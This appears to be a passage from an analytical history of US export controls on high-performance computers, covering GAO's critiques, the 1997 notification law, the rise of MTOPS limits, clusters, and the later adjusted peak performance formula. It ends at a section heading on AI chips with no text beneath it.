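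GAO's objection about the threat is stronger. The government had asked for an assessment of how countries of concern could use powerful computers, but the study concentrated on American uses. It gave only a general indication of foreign abilities and left the rest to policymakers and the intelligence services. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect the necessary data systematically. A former Defense Department official said the department had made no threat assessment because nobody had assigned it one. The department insisted that it had "considered" the risks in 1995, but it gave GAO no new documents to show how. In a companion report, GAO found that officials had still not identified how particular countries might use such computers, or at what performance levels, except for nuclear weapons.

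The missing assessment mattered because American requirements are a poor guide to other countries'. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that powerful computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, might now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. That range is far below the 7,000 MTOPS at which American applications clustered, and also below the study's lower bound. So if Goodman and colleagues were right about controllability, no export limit could have removed the danger that a threat assessment would have revealed, but the President would still have learned from it what he was giving up.

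GAO and Commerce disagreed most sharply about foreign supply. GAO used the statutory test of foreign availability, which counts only foreign goods that are unrestricted and sufficient in quantity. It found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market. Three Japanese companies competed with them globally, but two of them had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. One German company had made several sales there. Japan and Germany both restricted exports of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to some destinations. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer above 2,000 MTOPS. American officials put India's computers at about that level and China's at about 2,500. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but American officials could not confirm it. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries had no ready, unrestricted foreign source of computers above 2,000 MTOPS.

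Commerce called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept and said that worldwide availability, including American machines already abroad, was what mattered. This position was awkward because in March 1998 Commerce had told Congress that effective controls depended on setting limits above foreign availability. But GAO's finding does not refute the study. Goodman and colleagues had found that computers built in Russia, China and India were falling behind American workstations. They expected restricted buyers to get American machines through dealers, resale and upgrades, which do not require a foreign manufacturer.

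If nearly every supplier was American or had similar controls, as GAO's market survey indicated, suppliers could have made the machines harder to misuse. GAO suggested rating each computer at the highest performance it could reach after upgrades, or physically altering machines bound for tier 3 so that buyers could not add processors. A 1998 follow-up paper by two of the study's authors discussed the first option. The administration had reviewed neither option before raising the limits.

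Commerce also argued that computing power was secondary for many weapons, because a country needs test data, factories and skilled engineers as well. The argument has some merit, and the Stanford study had made a similar point about fighter aircraft. But when GAO asked for the research behind the claim, Commerce could cite only that study. The Defense Department's list of critical technologies described powerful computing as essential to modern warfare.

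The Defense Department objected that the study had been just one of many inputs. GAO examined all four sources that officials named and found that the study was the only one they consistently cited. The National Security Council refused GAO access to the material from the final decision, so the council's files may contain better reasons.

### Sales after the change

The new rule removed most of the licensing work. Applications for high-performance computer licences fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and Commerce's approvals fell from 395 to 42. Exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, though the two figures are not quite comparable because the first covers licensed machines above 1,500 MTOPS and the second covers reported exports of machines at 2,000 MTOPS or more. GAO also cautioned that the rule might not account for the whole change.

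From January 1996 to September 1997, 72% of the exported machines went to tier 1 countries. Tier 3 countries received 220, all without individual licences, including 77 for China and 19 for India. About 92% of all exported machines were between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers in China could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, so the limit affected only the most powerful computers that American companies were selling abroad.

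The growth in sales supports the study, but only weakly. Thousands of new machines a year are much harder to track than a few hundred, but looser controls probably caused part of the growth. Mass-market computers were also catching up. By 1998 a personal computer with a 350 megahertz Pentium II processor could rate 408 MTOPS, twice the level that had defined a supercomputer until 1994.

The government knew little about where many exported computers ended up. Exporters had to report the final user of each machine, but some listed their resellers instead. American officials could visit a buyer to confirm that a computer had arrived, but they were not trained to tell what it was doing. China refused such visits until June 1998.

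After the 1996 revision, American computers illegally reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16. GAO puts the number at 17 and the Congressional Research Service at 16. On 31 July 1998 the Justice Department announced that IBM East Europe/Asia, an IBM subsidiary, had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and would pay the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

Exporters needed a licence for any item they knew would go into nuclear weapons work, whatever its rating, so a different performance limit would not have changed whether this sale was lawful. The sale exposed the weakness of leaving companies to judge their own customers. A law of November 1997 partly returned that judgement to the government by requiring exporters to notify it before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries.

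### The Cox committee and China

In June 1998 the House of Representatives created a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of American technology to China. The committee approved its report unanimously on 30 December and released a declassified version in May 1999, according to *China's Technology Acquisitions*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service.

The committee counted 23 computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS that went to China without a licence in 1996, and 123 in 1997. Exporters gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. About three quarters of the machines were below 4,000 MTOPS. China had no real industry for making such computers and assembled its few large ones from Western processors. This agrees with GAO's findings on foreign supply and means that American policy largely determined what China could buy.

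The committee also judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. A country can design a warhead without a 2,000-MTOPS computer, and a full three-dimensional simulation of one requires a million MTOPS, more than 140 times the civilian limit. Machines between 2,000 and 10,000 MTOPS could run simpler two-dimensional models. The committee feared that these machines might help China exploit stolen American warhead designs without further tests, but it acknowledged that their exact value was unclear and that it had limited information on how China used them.

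The committee's criticism of inspections was better supported. It called the June 1998 agreement with China wholly inadequate. Under the agreement, China could decline any American request for an inspection, China's own ministry would carry out the inspection, and none could take place more than six months after a computer arrived. The two countries had completed one inspection by mid-November.

The committee described a case that shows how a computer could evade the tier controls. In December 1996 a Hong Kong dealer for the American company Sun Microsystems sold a powerful computer to a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The computer was resold before delivery, and in March 1997 it went to an address in Changsha that the dealer believed was a technical college. China's trade ministry later told the American embassy that the college did not exist and that the real buyer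 was a company with military ties. Sun recovered the computer in November 1997, after a Commerce Department official had asked the embassy to identify the customer.

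## The 1997 statute and the rise from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

By the autumn of 1997, civilian customers in China and Russia could buy American computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. Federal investigators were looking into alleged sales by IBM and Silicon Graphics to nuclear weapons sites in both countries. Congress responded with sections 1211 to 1215 of the annual defense act, which President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. Civilian sales could still go ahead without a licence, but the government now had ten days to stop any sale above 2,000 MTOPS.

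Clinton signed the act seven months before the House created the Cox committee in June 1998. McLoughlin and Fergusson nonetheless describe the act as a response to the committee, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* dates Congress's action to November 1998.

### What the law required

The idea came from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which in April 1997 urged a House subcommittee to require a licence for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to a tier 3 country. According to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, an amendment to require this passed the House but failed in the Senate, both times by a large margin. Negotiators from the two chambers then settled on advance notification.

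Under section 1211, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department in writing before shipping such a computer to tier 3. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The sale could go ahead unless any of the five agencies objected in writing within ten days, in which case the exporter had to apply for a licence. Exporters selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military users still had to apply for a licence directly.

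The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries supplied computers up to the new level, all the militarily significant uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on American security. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days.

Removing a country from the list required a report and a 120-day wait. The President could not remove China or Russia, because they were nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, or India, Israel or Pakistan, because they had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

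Section 1212 required a report on all exports above 2,000 MTOPS since January 1996. Section 1213 required Commerce to check every such computer after delivery to a tier 3 country and to explain to Congress any check it did not make. Section 1214 required a study from GAO and required Commerce to help exporters identify questionable buyers. Section 1215 named the committees to receive the reports.

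William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, predicted that "the absurdity of this provision will become obvious" as computers improved. He was right about section 1213 in particular. The President could raise the level for notices but not for inspections, so Commerce would have had to keep inspecting 2,000-MTOPS machines "in perpetuity", as Reinsch put it, long after they became ordinary. Congress corrected this in October 1999 by tying inspections to the notification level.

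The administration also complained about the workload. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam", although Reinsch had testified in April that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. But according to GAO, the government approved exports of 4,092 computers and processor upgrades to tier 3 countries from the signing of the act to late August 1999, or about 44 a week, though exporters may not have shipped all of them. Of the approved items, 1,924 were for China.

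GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* examined 938 proposed exports to supposedly civilian buyers and found that the government had let most of them proceed without a licence. Citing GAO's work, a speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing argued that the government nevertheless needed to see where the machines were going, because more than 10% of the notices had led officials to demand a licence application on security grounds.

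The inspections were less successful. Commerce had completed checks on 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998 that needed one, all with favourable results. Another check, still under way, had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by January 2002 the backlog was about 700, including machines no longer powerful enough to be worth checking.

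### Licence limits and notification limits

After the 1997 act, two limits applied to exports to tier 3. Above the licence limit, an exporter had to obtain a licence. Between the notification limit and the licence limit, the exporter had only to give notice and wait ten days. In April 2000, for example, a company could sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian university in Beijing without giving notice. It would have had to give notice for a 15,000-MTOPS computer and obtain a licence for a 25,000-MTOPS one.

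The President could change the licence limit at once by regulation, but changes to the notification limit had to wait for Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration put the first three increases into effect through *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), a rule of 10 March 2000 (Federal Register, 2000), and *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (October 2000). The dates for the fourth increase come from *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), a web page that also lists earlier changes, and the date for the fifth comes from a Bureau of Export Administration rule (2002).

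The table gives the limits for China and Russia in MTOPS, with the date on which each took effect.

| Announced | Licence limit, civilian buyers | Licence limit, military buyers | Notification limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force before the increases | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 July 1999 | 12,300 (3 August 1999) | 6,500 (23 January 2000) | 6,500 (23 January 2000) |
| 1 February 2000 | 20,000 (10 March 2000) | 12,500 (14 August 2000) | 12,500 (14 August 2000) |
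| 3 August 2000 | 28,000 (13 October 2000) | 28,000 (13 October 2000) | 28,000 (26 February 2001) |
| 10 January 2001 | 85,000 (19 January 2001) | 85,000 (19 January 2001) | 85,000 (20 March 2001) |
| 2 January 2002 | 190,000 (3 March 2002) | 190,000 (3 March 2002) | 190,000 (March 2002) |

Sales to nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes still needed a licence at any of these levels.

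The Bureau dates the last increase to 3 March 2002, while McLoughlin and Fergusson date it to 5 March. The Bureau's date is exactly 60 days after the announcement. By then, a new notification limit had a 60-day waiting period, so the administration probably raised both limits together.

The licence and notification limits were easy to confuse. In its November 2000 comments on a draft GAO report, Commerce discussed the 28,000 MTOPS notification limit where GAO had meant the licence limit of the same size. GAO replied by quoting the President's letter to Congress, under which the licence limit took effect immediately but the notification limit could not take effect until later.

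The 180-day wait was long for a market where chips improved every few months. The notification limit of 28,000 MTOPS took effect on 26 February 2001, more than a month after the licence limit had risen to 85,000, and lasted 22 days. In October 2000 Congress had cut the wait to 60 days for later changes (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). McLoughlin and Fergusson say the wait had been 120 days, but that was the wait for removing a country from the list, which did not change.

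Once both limits stood at 85,000 MTOPS, no range remained in which an exporter could give notice instead of applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that, from 20 March 2001, exporters using the licence exception no longer had to notify it. The notification procedure at the centre of the 1997 act had lasted a little over three years. The act remained law, and in 2017 President Trump delegated writing the reports it required to the Secretary of Commerce.

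Other countries got access to faster computers without waiting for the tier 3 limit to rise. The administration moved Romania and Estonia out of tier 3 in 2000 and Lithuania in 2001. The tier 2 limit rose from 10,000 to 45,000 MTOPS in three steps, and in January 2001 Clinton merged tier 2 into tier 1, which had no limit. The near-embargo on tier 4 did not change, according to a White House fact sheet in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2001 News* (2001).

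### How officials chose the numbers

The 1995 Stanford study had based the lower bound for a control limit on the performance of computers that could not be controlled, and the upper bound on military needs. In its July 1999 report to Congress, the administration abandoned the upper bound because it had found military uses at every level of performance and concluded that no limit could separate military computers from harmless ones. With only the lower bound left, each new limit depended on a forecast of the computers buyers would soon be able to get despite the controls.

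The forecast of July 1999 was about servers using Intel's Pentium III Xeon chip. Intel expected a 750 megahertz version by July 2000, and gave GAO these estimates:

| Processors in the machine | Estimated rating (MTOPS) | Limit announced in July 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,750 | |
| 2 | 3,250 | |
| 4 | 6,250 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| 8 | 12,251 | 12,300 for civilian buyers |

The estimates fit the CTP formula if a chip counts as two computing elements of 1,000 MTOPS each. After the usual discount, one chip rates 1,750 MTOPS and each extra chip adds 1,500, so a server with eight chips rates 12,250. The civilian limit was thus about 50 MTOPS above that server's expected rating, a year before the server was due.

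The civilian and military limits differed in 1999 and 2000 because officials thought that buyers could easily obtain or assemble machines with four processors, but that machines with eight were somewhat harder to get. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers because, it said, better chips, boards and operating systems had removed the difference between the two sizes of machine. Exporters no longer had to work out whether an ordinary customer in Beijing was military, though they still had to look out for weapons programmes.

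In August 2000 the administration made a new forecast, again using figures from the industry. The fastest mass-market chips then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. A chip of 6,100 MTOPS was due that autumn, and a machine with four of them would rate about 24,000. The administration also expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. It set the limit slightly above that, at 28,000.

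Going by the Xeon estimates, an eight-processor machine rates about seven times as high as one of its chips. A machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS would therefore use chips of about 3,700 MTOPS, which were already on the market in August 2000. An eight-processor machine with that autumn's new 6,100-MTOPS chips would have rated well over 40,000, so the limit of 28,000 could last only until manufacturers built such machines. Officials knew about the new chip when they chose the limit, which Clinton replaced after 98 days.

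The later increases allowed for computers expected further in the future. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the limit of 190,000 MTOPS was reportedly based on Intel's Itanium, a server chip that rated 6,500 MTOPS by itself. A popular server design combined 32 of these chips and rated 190,000, which is less than 32 times 6,500 because of the formula's discount.

GAO accepted that computers were getting faster but doubted that the government had shown they were uncontrollable. No law or regulation defined "uncontrollable" or "widely available". The Defense Department said that companies would make millions of four- and eight-processor machines, but an industry study it had used put sales in 2000 at about 550,000 machines able to take four processors and fewer than 200,000 able to take eight. Three of the largest makers told GAO that customers had to return to the manufacturer before adding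 a Pentium III processor to an eight-processor machine, because the manufacturer had to modify the chip.

The Defense Department exaggerated the sales, but this matters less than GAO suggested. Even 200,000 machines from several makers is far more than the few thousand that manufacturers had said in 1995 they could track. GAO's evidence about upgrades is more damaging to the department's case, because a buyer who needs the manufacturer's help to add processors can't add them unnoticed.

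Another option was to stop forecasting and tie the limit to the market automatically. John Podesta, Clinton's chief of staff, said in July 1999 that he wanted a system that did not depend on "ad hoc judgments". In a version from Sandia National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, the Commerce Secretary would determine every six months which chips had entered mass production, and the licence limit would be a multiple of one such chip's rating. The Defense Department rejected automatic indexing. One official told GAO that an index based on sales would have nothing to do with national security. That is true, but the forecasts had much the same defect because they also followed the market.

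### The Power Mac G4

In the months before the first increase in the notification limit, the law applied to some home computers. Apple launched the Power Mac G4 at the end of August 1999 with Motorola's G4 chip. The 400 megahertz version rated 2,469 MTOPS according to GAO's figures, well above the 2,000 that Congress had written into law. AMD's 700 megahertz Athlon, a chip for ordinary personal computers, rated 2,130. Intel's 733 megahertz Pentium III was still below the limit at 1,710.

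The G4's rating was high because it did more work per clock cycle, scoring about 6.2 MTOPS per megahertz against 2.3 for the Pentium III. Faster versions of the chip had correspondingly higher ratings.

The United States restricted exports of the Power Mac but did not ban them. An exporter could ship one to a civilian buyer in China without a licence, because the civilian licence limit was already 12,300 MTOPS, but had to give notice and wait ten days. Sales to a military buyer there required a licence. Both requirements ended on 23 January 2000, when the notification limit and the military licence limit rose to 6,500 MTOPS. The administration had announced that increase two months before Apple launched the computer, so the requirements applied to it mainly because of the 180-day wait.

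In late 1999, American companies could sell processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS directly to civilian users in China and Russia, and the circuit boards and other components for four- and eight-processor machines were also largely uncontrolled. A civilian buyer could therefore import the parts and assemble a computer above the notification limit without anyone notifying Commerce.

### Military uses below the new limits

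The administration relied on a sequel to the 1995 study for the military side of its reports to Congress. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) retested the same three premises. It concluded that hardware controls were still viable, although much weaker than before, and found plenty of military applications but few that strongly satisfied all three premises.

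The study listed applications and the performance ratings of the computers that ran them. GAO's summary of that list, combined with the dates of the new limits, shows when a conventional military buyer in China or Russia could first get a computer at each performance level without a licence.

| Rating (MTOPS) | Examples of applications | No licence needed from |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 6,000 | Design of the Joint Strike Fighter, some submarine-detection sensors | 23 January 2000 |
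| 8,000 to 9,000 | Submarine design for shallow water, infrared tracking from ships | 14 August 2000 |
| 10,000 to 12,000 | Global and regional weather, image processing | 14 August 2000 |
| 15,500 to 17,500 | Turbulence around aircraft in extreme conditions | 13 October 2000 |
| 20,000 to 22,000 | Blast effects on underground structures, advanced aircraft design | 13 October 2000 |

The limit rose above all five groups within nine months. This doesn't prove that the sales were dangerous, since Goodman, Wolcott and Homer warned that a rating only roughly indicates what an application needs. But the 1997 act required the President to consider these uses, and he only partly did so.

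In December 2000 GAO compared the President's August report with the 1998 study. The study identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 between 20,000 and 28,000, the range the new limit opened to civilian buyers. The President's report mentioned 22. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency wrote that part of the report. Its officials said they had no resources for their own review and had chosen three of the study's ten categories.

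The count of 22 is approximate, because the report's descriptions were too vague for GAO to be sure which applications were distinct. Five of the 22 had no specific rating, only a range from 1,000 to 115,000 MTOPS. Even so, the report fell far short of covering "all potential uses," which the act required.

GAO's more serious complaint was about the effect on security. The administration told Congress that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries were unlikely to make good military use of powerful computers. Officials cited the 1998 study as their basis, but the study stated that it could not establish which countries could use computers productively for which applications. Requests to American security agencies for this information had produced few answers. The President's reports acknowledged that Russia and China had the necessary skills but did not mention India, where GAO identified organisations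 that used powerful computers for military work and were already on Commerce's list of risky buyers.

The Defense Department replied that it had meant its examples to show how widespread military computing was, and that almost any computer could do some of it. In 1999, Defense and Commerce had argued that the real security issue was the health of the American computer industry, on which the armed forces depended. GAO agreed that this mattered but noted that Congress had asked a different question. It also pointed out that tier 3 countries had received only 6% of American exports of these computers between January 1996 and September 1997, so it was hard to see how licensing exports to that group could endanger the industry.

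### Clusters of ordinary computers

The best-known finding in GAO's December 2000 report concerns clusters, which Commerce's technical advisers had said in May 1999 could reach about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000, and its analysts wrote that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". The figure was two and a half times the limit Clinton set later in 2000.

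The President's reports discussed clusters and described them as cheap and widespread, but left out that clusters had already passed the new limits. GAO observed that including this fact would have shown that the control system did not work.

Livermore estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. The software was available worldwide, some of it free on the internet, and programmers could write for a cluster as they did for most commercial parallel computers. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility, on Commerce's list of buyers linked to weapons programmes, advertised its own design, which used workstations linked by commercial connections.

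Running a cluster was harder than building one. Officials at Los Alamos, the third weapons laboratory, said that someone had to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and the archives. American laboratories paid manufacturers for software that did this work. Without it, staff had to do it by hand, though officials at Livermore thought this would be less of a problem for India and China, which had plenty of cheap skilled labour.

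The figure of 70,000 MTOPS needs some caution, because GAO itself warned against simply adding up the ratings of linked computers. Livermore estimated that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that ratio holds for machines with the same nominal rating, a 70,000-MTOPS cluster would perform like a purpose-built machine of about 23,000 MTOPS, which is below the limit of 28,000. The limit would then still have constrained a buyer who needed one very fast machine, but not by much, since a larger cluster would make up the difference.

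Commerce's advisers and a Defense Department official named two kinds of work that could not run on clusters: problems that cannot be split into parallel parts, and battlefield systems that need an immediate answer. Controls on single machines could still be effective for this work. The administration said in its August 2000 report that a small number of such applications existed, but did not identify them.

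### Calls to abandon the measure

GAO collected 12 ideas for replacing or supplementing the controls, and the government had not fully assessed any of them. Besides the alternative ratings that Commerce's advisers had considered, there were several that did not depend on MTOPS:

- Require a licence for any computer fast enough for the list of the world's 500 most powerful, which two universities updated twice a year. The list used a public test, and the limit would have risen with the field.
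- Fit exported computers with devices to monitor them remotely. The buyer would have to cooperate and could tamper with the device, and officials said that monitoring could not reveal what a program was for.
- Control the speed at which processors exchange data with main memory. This would have singled out the specialised supercomputers of Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which could handle problems that clusters could not.
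- Accept that other countries would have the computers, and develop military countermeasures.

The memory proposal had an advantage over the others because manufacturers could realistically track the whole market for specialised supercomputers, which industry experts put at about 300 a year. The Defense Department was still reviewing the proposal and gave GAO few details.

GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to examine all the options. The Energy Department agreed. Commerce and Defense accepted most of the findings but said they were already studying the matter. They supplied no documents describing this work when GAO asked for them.

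Two more reports followed within months, both summarised by McLoughlin and Fergusson. In February 2001 the Defense Science Board called for an end to MTOPS as the basis of controls and argued that existing controls on software were a more reliable way to keep technology from tier 3 countries. In April the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) rejected both the use of any single measure and the computer controls themselves, and argued that national security depended on a strong computer industry as well as on denying technology to opponents.

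The Board's alternative also had problems. Most of the officials and company representatives GAO interviewed thought the software worth controlling was already classified, restricted or a trade secret, and that nobody could control the rest. The director of the Pentagon's supercomputing programme was less pessimistic, noting that some commercial programs would not run without a key that the seller issued each year. Such keys could protect specialised engineering software, but a country with good programmers could write its own software.

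Clinton had reached a similar view to CSIS by the end of his presidency. When he raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001, he said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed. He kept them because the 1997 act required them, but recommended that the next administration ask Congress to repeal the act's provisions.

### The case for keeping controls

Supporters of the controls made arguments that did not depend on MTOPS being a good measure. Some argued that selling advanced technology to countries that might spread weapons could not make the United States safer, even if the sales helped industry. Senator Jon Kyl told the Senate in September 2001 that the fight against proliferation required "some degree of self-discipline within our own borders". Others valued the information in the notices that exporters had been required to send the government, although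 the notices had stopped by then.

The cost to industry was also modest, at least by 2004. That year the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China, about 3% of its worldwide exports of these goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software for China totalled $35 million in fiscal 2004. The limit was already 190,000 MTOPS, so these figures are weak evidence of what a lower limit would have cost. Companies replied that foreign sales paid for the research behind the next generation of computers, and that the armed forces increasingly bought commercial products.

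In May 2003 the House rejected an amendment to repeal the computer provisions of the 1997 act by 217 votes to 207. By then the notification procedure had been idle for two years. The vote preserved the inspections, the rule that China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan must stay on the list, and the requirement to send Congress a report and wait 60 days before each increase.

The executive branch kept loosening the rules it controlled. In January 2003 it removed the licence requirement for most exports of general-purpose processors but kept it for military users in countries such as China and Russia. In December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003), it raised the control-list threshold for computers from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. Exporters could then ship computers below that level to any country not under embargo or sanctions without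 relying on a licence exception.

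## Adjusted peak performance, the measure that replaced MTOPS

Raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS did not fix the measure itself. In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments reviewed the computers their programmes needed and ran benchmark tests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the review found that governments could still control one class of machine, high-end systems built to order. MTOPS did not reliably distinguish these systems from other computers.

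A committee of industry and government experts wrote a new formula, adjusted peak performance (APP). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2005, and the members accepted it unanimously. They adopted it at their December meeting, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). President Bush reported the change to Congress on 3 February 2006, as the 1997 act required, and the Bureau put it into effect on 24 April.

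The Bureau had two main complaints about the old formula, composite theoretical performance (CTP). First, it counted operations on short numbers. By the 2000s cheap processors had special circuits for performing many of these operations at once, mainly for sound and video, which inflated their ratings by up to a factor of 2. Second, CTP treated ordinary processors and vector processors alike. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long list of numbers, and supercomputers built around vector processors usually came closer to their peak speed on scientific programs. The formula had also become so hard to apply that exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's design secrets, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

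Officials had considered adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the measure, but these were hard to define or required still more proprietary data, so they chose a simpler formula.

### How to calculate APP

APP counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. An exporter first finds the peak rate, R, of each processor:

R = F × FPO

F is the clock speed and FPO is the number of these operations that the processor can complete per clock cycle. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

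APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor must have built-in vector instructions, at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers of at least 64 numbers each. Each core of a multi-core chip counts as a processor. With R in teraflops, the total is in weighted teraflops.

The weights are a rough substitute for the memory and connection speeds that the formula leaves out. Officials chose 0.9 after comparing how vector and non-vector machines performed on real applications and on Linpack, the standard test that Commerce's advisers had considered in 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security called 0.3 a rough approximation and acknowledged that existing systems varied widely in efficiency.

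One example in the Bureau's guide is the Cray XT3, a supercomputer built with AMD's Opteron, an ordinary server processor. An Opteron at 2.6 gigahertz completes two 64-bit operations per cycle, so its R is 0.0052 teraflops and its APP is 0.3 × 0.0052, or 0.00156 WT. An XT3 with 1,024 Opterons has an APP of about 1.6 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit.

Cray's X1E used vector processors that ran at 1.13 gigahertz and completed 16 operations per cycle. Each had a rating of 0.0163 WT, about ten times that of an Opteron. A system needed 47 of them to exceed the limit, compared with 481 Opterons. Without the weights, the vector processor's rating would have been only about three and a half times the Opteron's.

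The formula ignores whole-number arithmetic. Sun's Fire T2000 server had eight cores that shared one slow floating-point unit, so it rated only 0.00011 WT, about a fourteenth of a single Opteron's rating, although it handled other work well. APP thus left out much of the computation used in codebreaking, which CTP had covered, but this probably mattered little because linked workstations were already good at codebreaking.

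The new limit was also much looser for ordinary processors. By the guide's figures, a server with 32 Intel Itanium 2 processors at 1.6 gigahertz, similar to the one on which the old limit was based, rates about 0.06 WT, a twelfth of the new limit. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006), the President told Congress that the new formula separated special-order machines from readily available ones more accurately. This fairly describes the formula's purpose, but part of the separation came from raising the limit.

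The change affected few companies, since the Commerce Department had approved only 13 computer licences in fiscal 2005, worth nearly $4.4 million. The Bureau expected the change to cut applications by about 90%, or six applications, over the next six months.

The rules for microprocessors kept using CTP for a while after the rules for whole computers had dropped it. According to Intel, the Bureau introduced a separate measure for processors in November 2007, in billions of floating-point operations per second.

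### Clusters under the new measure

APP left the same gap for clusters as MTOPS had. Exporters did not add up the performance of computers joined by common commercial networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, so a cluster had the same rating as its fastest single machine, or node.

A cluster of 256 servers linked by Ethernet, each with four of the Opterons in the Cray example, would contain 1,024 processors, as many as the XT3. Its APP would be 0.00624 WT, less than a hundredth of the limit. The XT3's APP was 256 times higher because Cray had designed a special network for it, and the rules required exporters to add up processors joined by such hardware.

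This difference was larger than any plausible difference in performance, and the two systems would have been nearly equal on jobs that split into independent pieces. Silicon Graphics sold the Altix 4700, which could include 10,240 processors in 20 nodes. Because InfiniBand and Ethernet connected the nodes, the machine was rated as a single node, at 0.98 WT, rather than at the 19.7 WT for all its processors combined.

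Officials deliberately accepted this result. China already had clusters of ordinary computers on the list of the world's 500 fastest machines, and the Bureau of Industry and Security cited them as a reason for setting the limit at 0.75 WT. The government was now controlling particular kinds of machine instead of trying to limit how much computing power a country could assemble. It hoped that these machines did some military work that clusters could not.

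In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the rule further. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) removed the requirement to add up the ratings of processors that had separate memories but were joined by specially designed hardware. Only processors that shared memory still counted together. A machine like the XT3, whose processors each had their own memory, would probably have dropped from 1.6 WT to the rating of one processor.

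### The limit from 2006 to 2026

Wassenaar's members kept raising the limit as processors improved, and the United States followed. The dates and values come from the 2006 rule, a 2011 Federal Register rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014).

| Wassenaar decision | US limit (WT) | In effect from |
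|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 | 24 April 2006 |
| December 2009 | 1.5 | 24 June 2011 |
| December 2011 | 3.0 | 2 July 2012 |
| December 2013 | 8.0 | 30 August 2014 |

The first increase took 18 months to reach American exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) states that in September 2010 the Bureau adopted other changes from the 2009 meeting but held this one back until the President had reported to Congress. President Obama sent the report in February 2011. The 1997 act therefore still slowed the process, although most of the delay came before the report rather than during the 60-day wait after it.

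The Bureau justified the increases by citing changes in the market, as it had under MTOPS. For the 2012 increase, it pointed to two manufacturers' announcements of eight-core processors in spring 2010 and predicted that supercomputer builders would adopt them rapidly. Two years later, it observed that the number of cores had grown and that each core had also become better at 64-bit arithmetic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the limit again in US rules. The Bureau then amended the computer entry, 4A003, effective 25 September 2017 (Federal Register), and again in a 2023 rule that implemented decisions from Wassenaar's December 2021 meeting (Federal Register). The limit in 2026 appears to be 70 WT, about 93 times the original limit.

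Ordinary servers made increases of this kind hard to avoid. AMD (2026) gives its EPYC 9965, a standard server processor, an APP of 5.391 WT. That is seven times the 2006 limit, and a server with two of these chips rates about 10.8 WT, which also exceeds the 2014 limit.

AMD published those figures in April 2026 for exporters who need to classify a computer. Intel offers similar lists, dated April 2025, for its current processors. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security still required an APP figure in licence applications for computers.

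### Why APP misses AI chips

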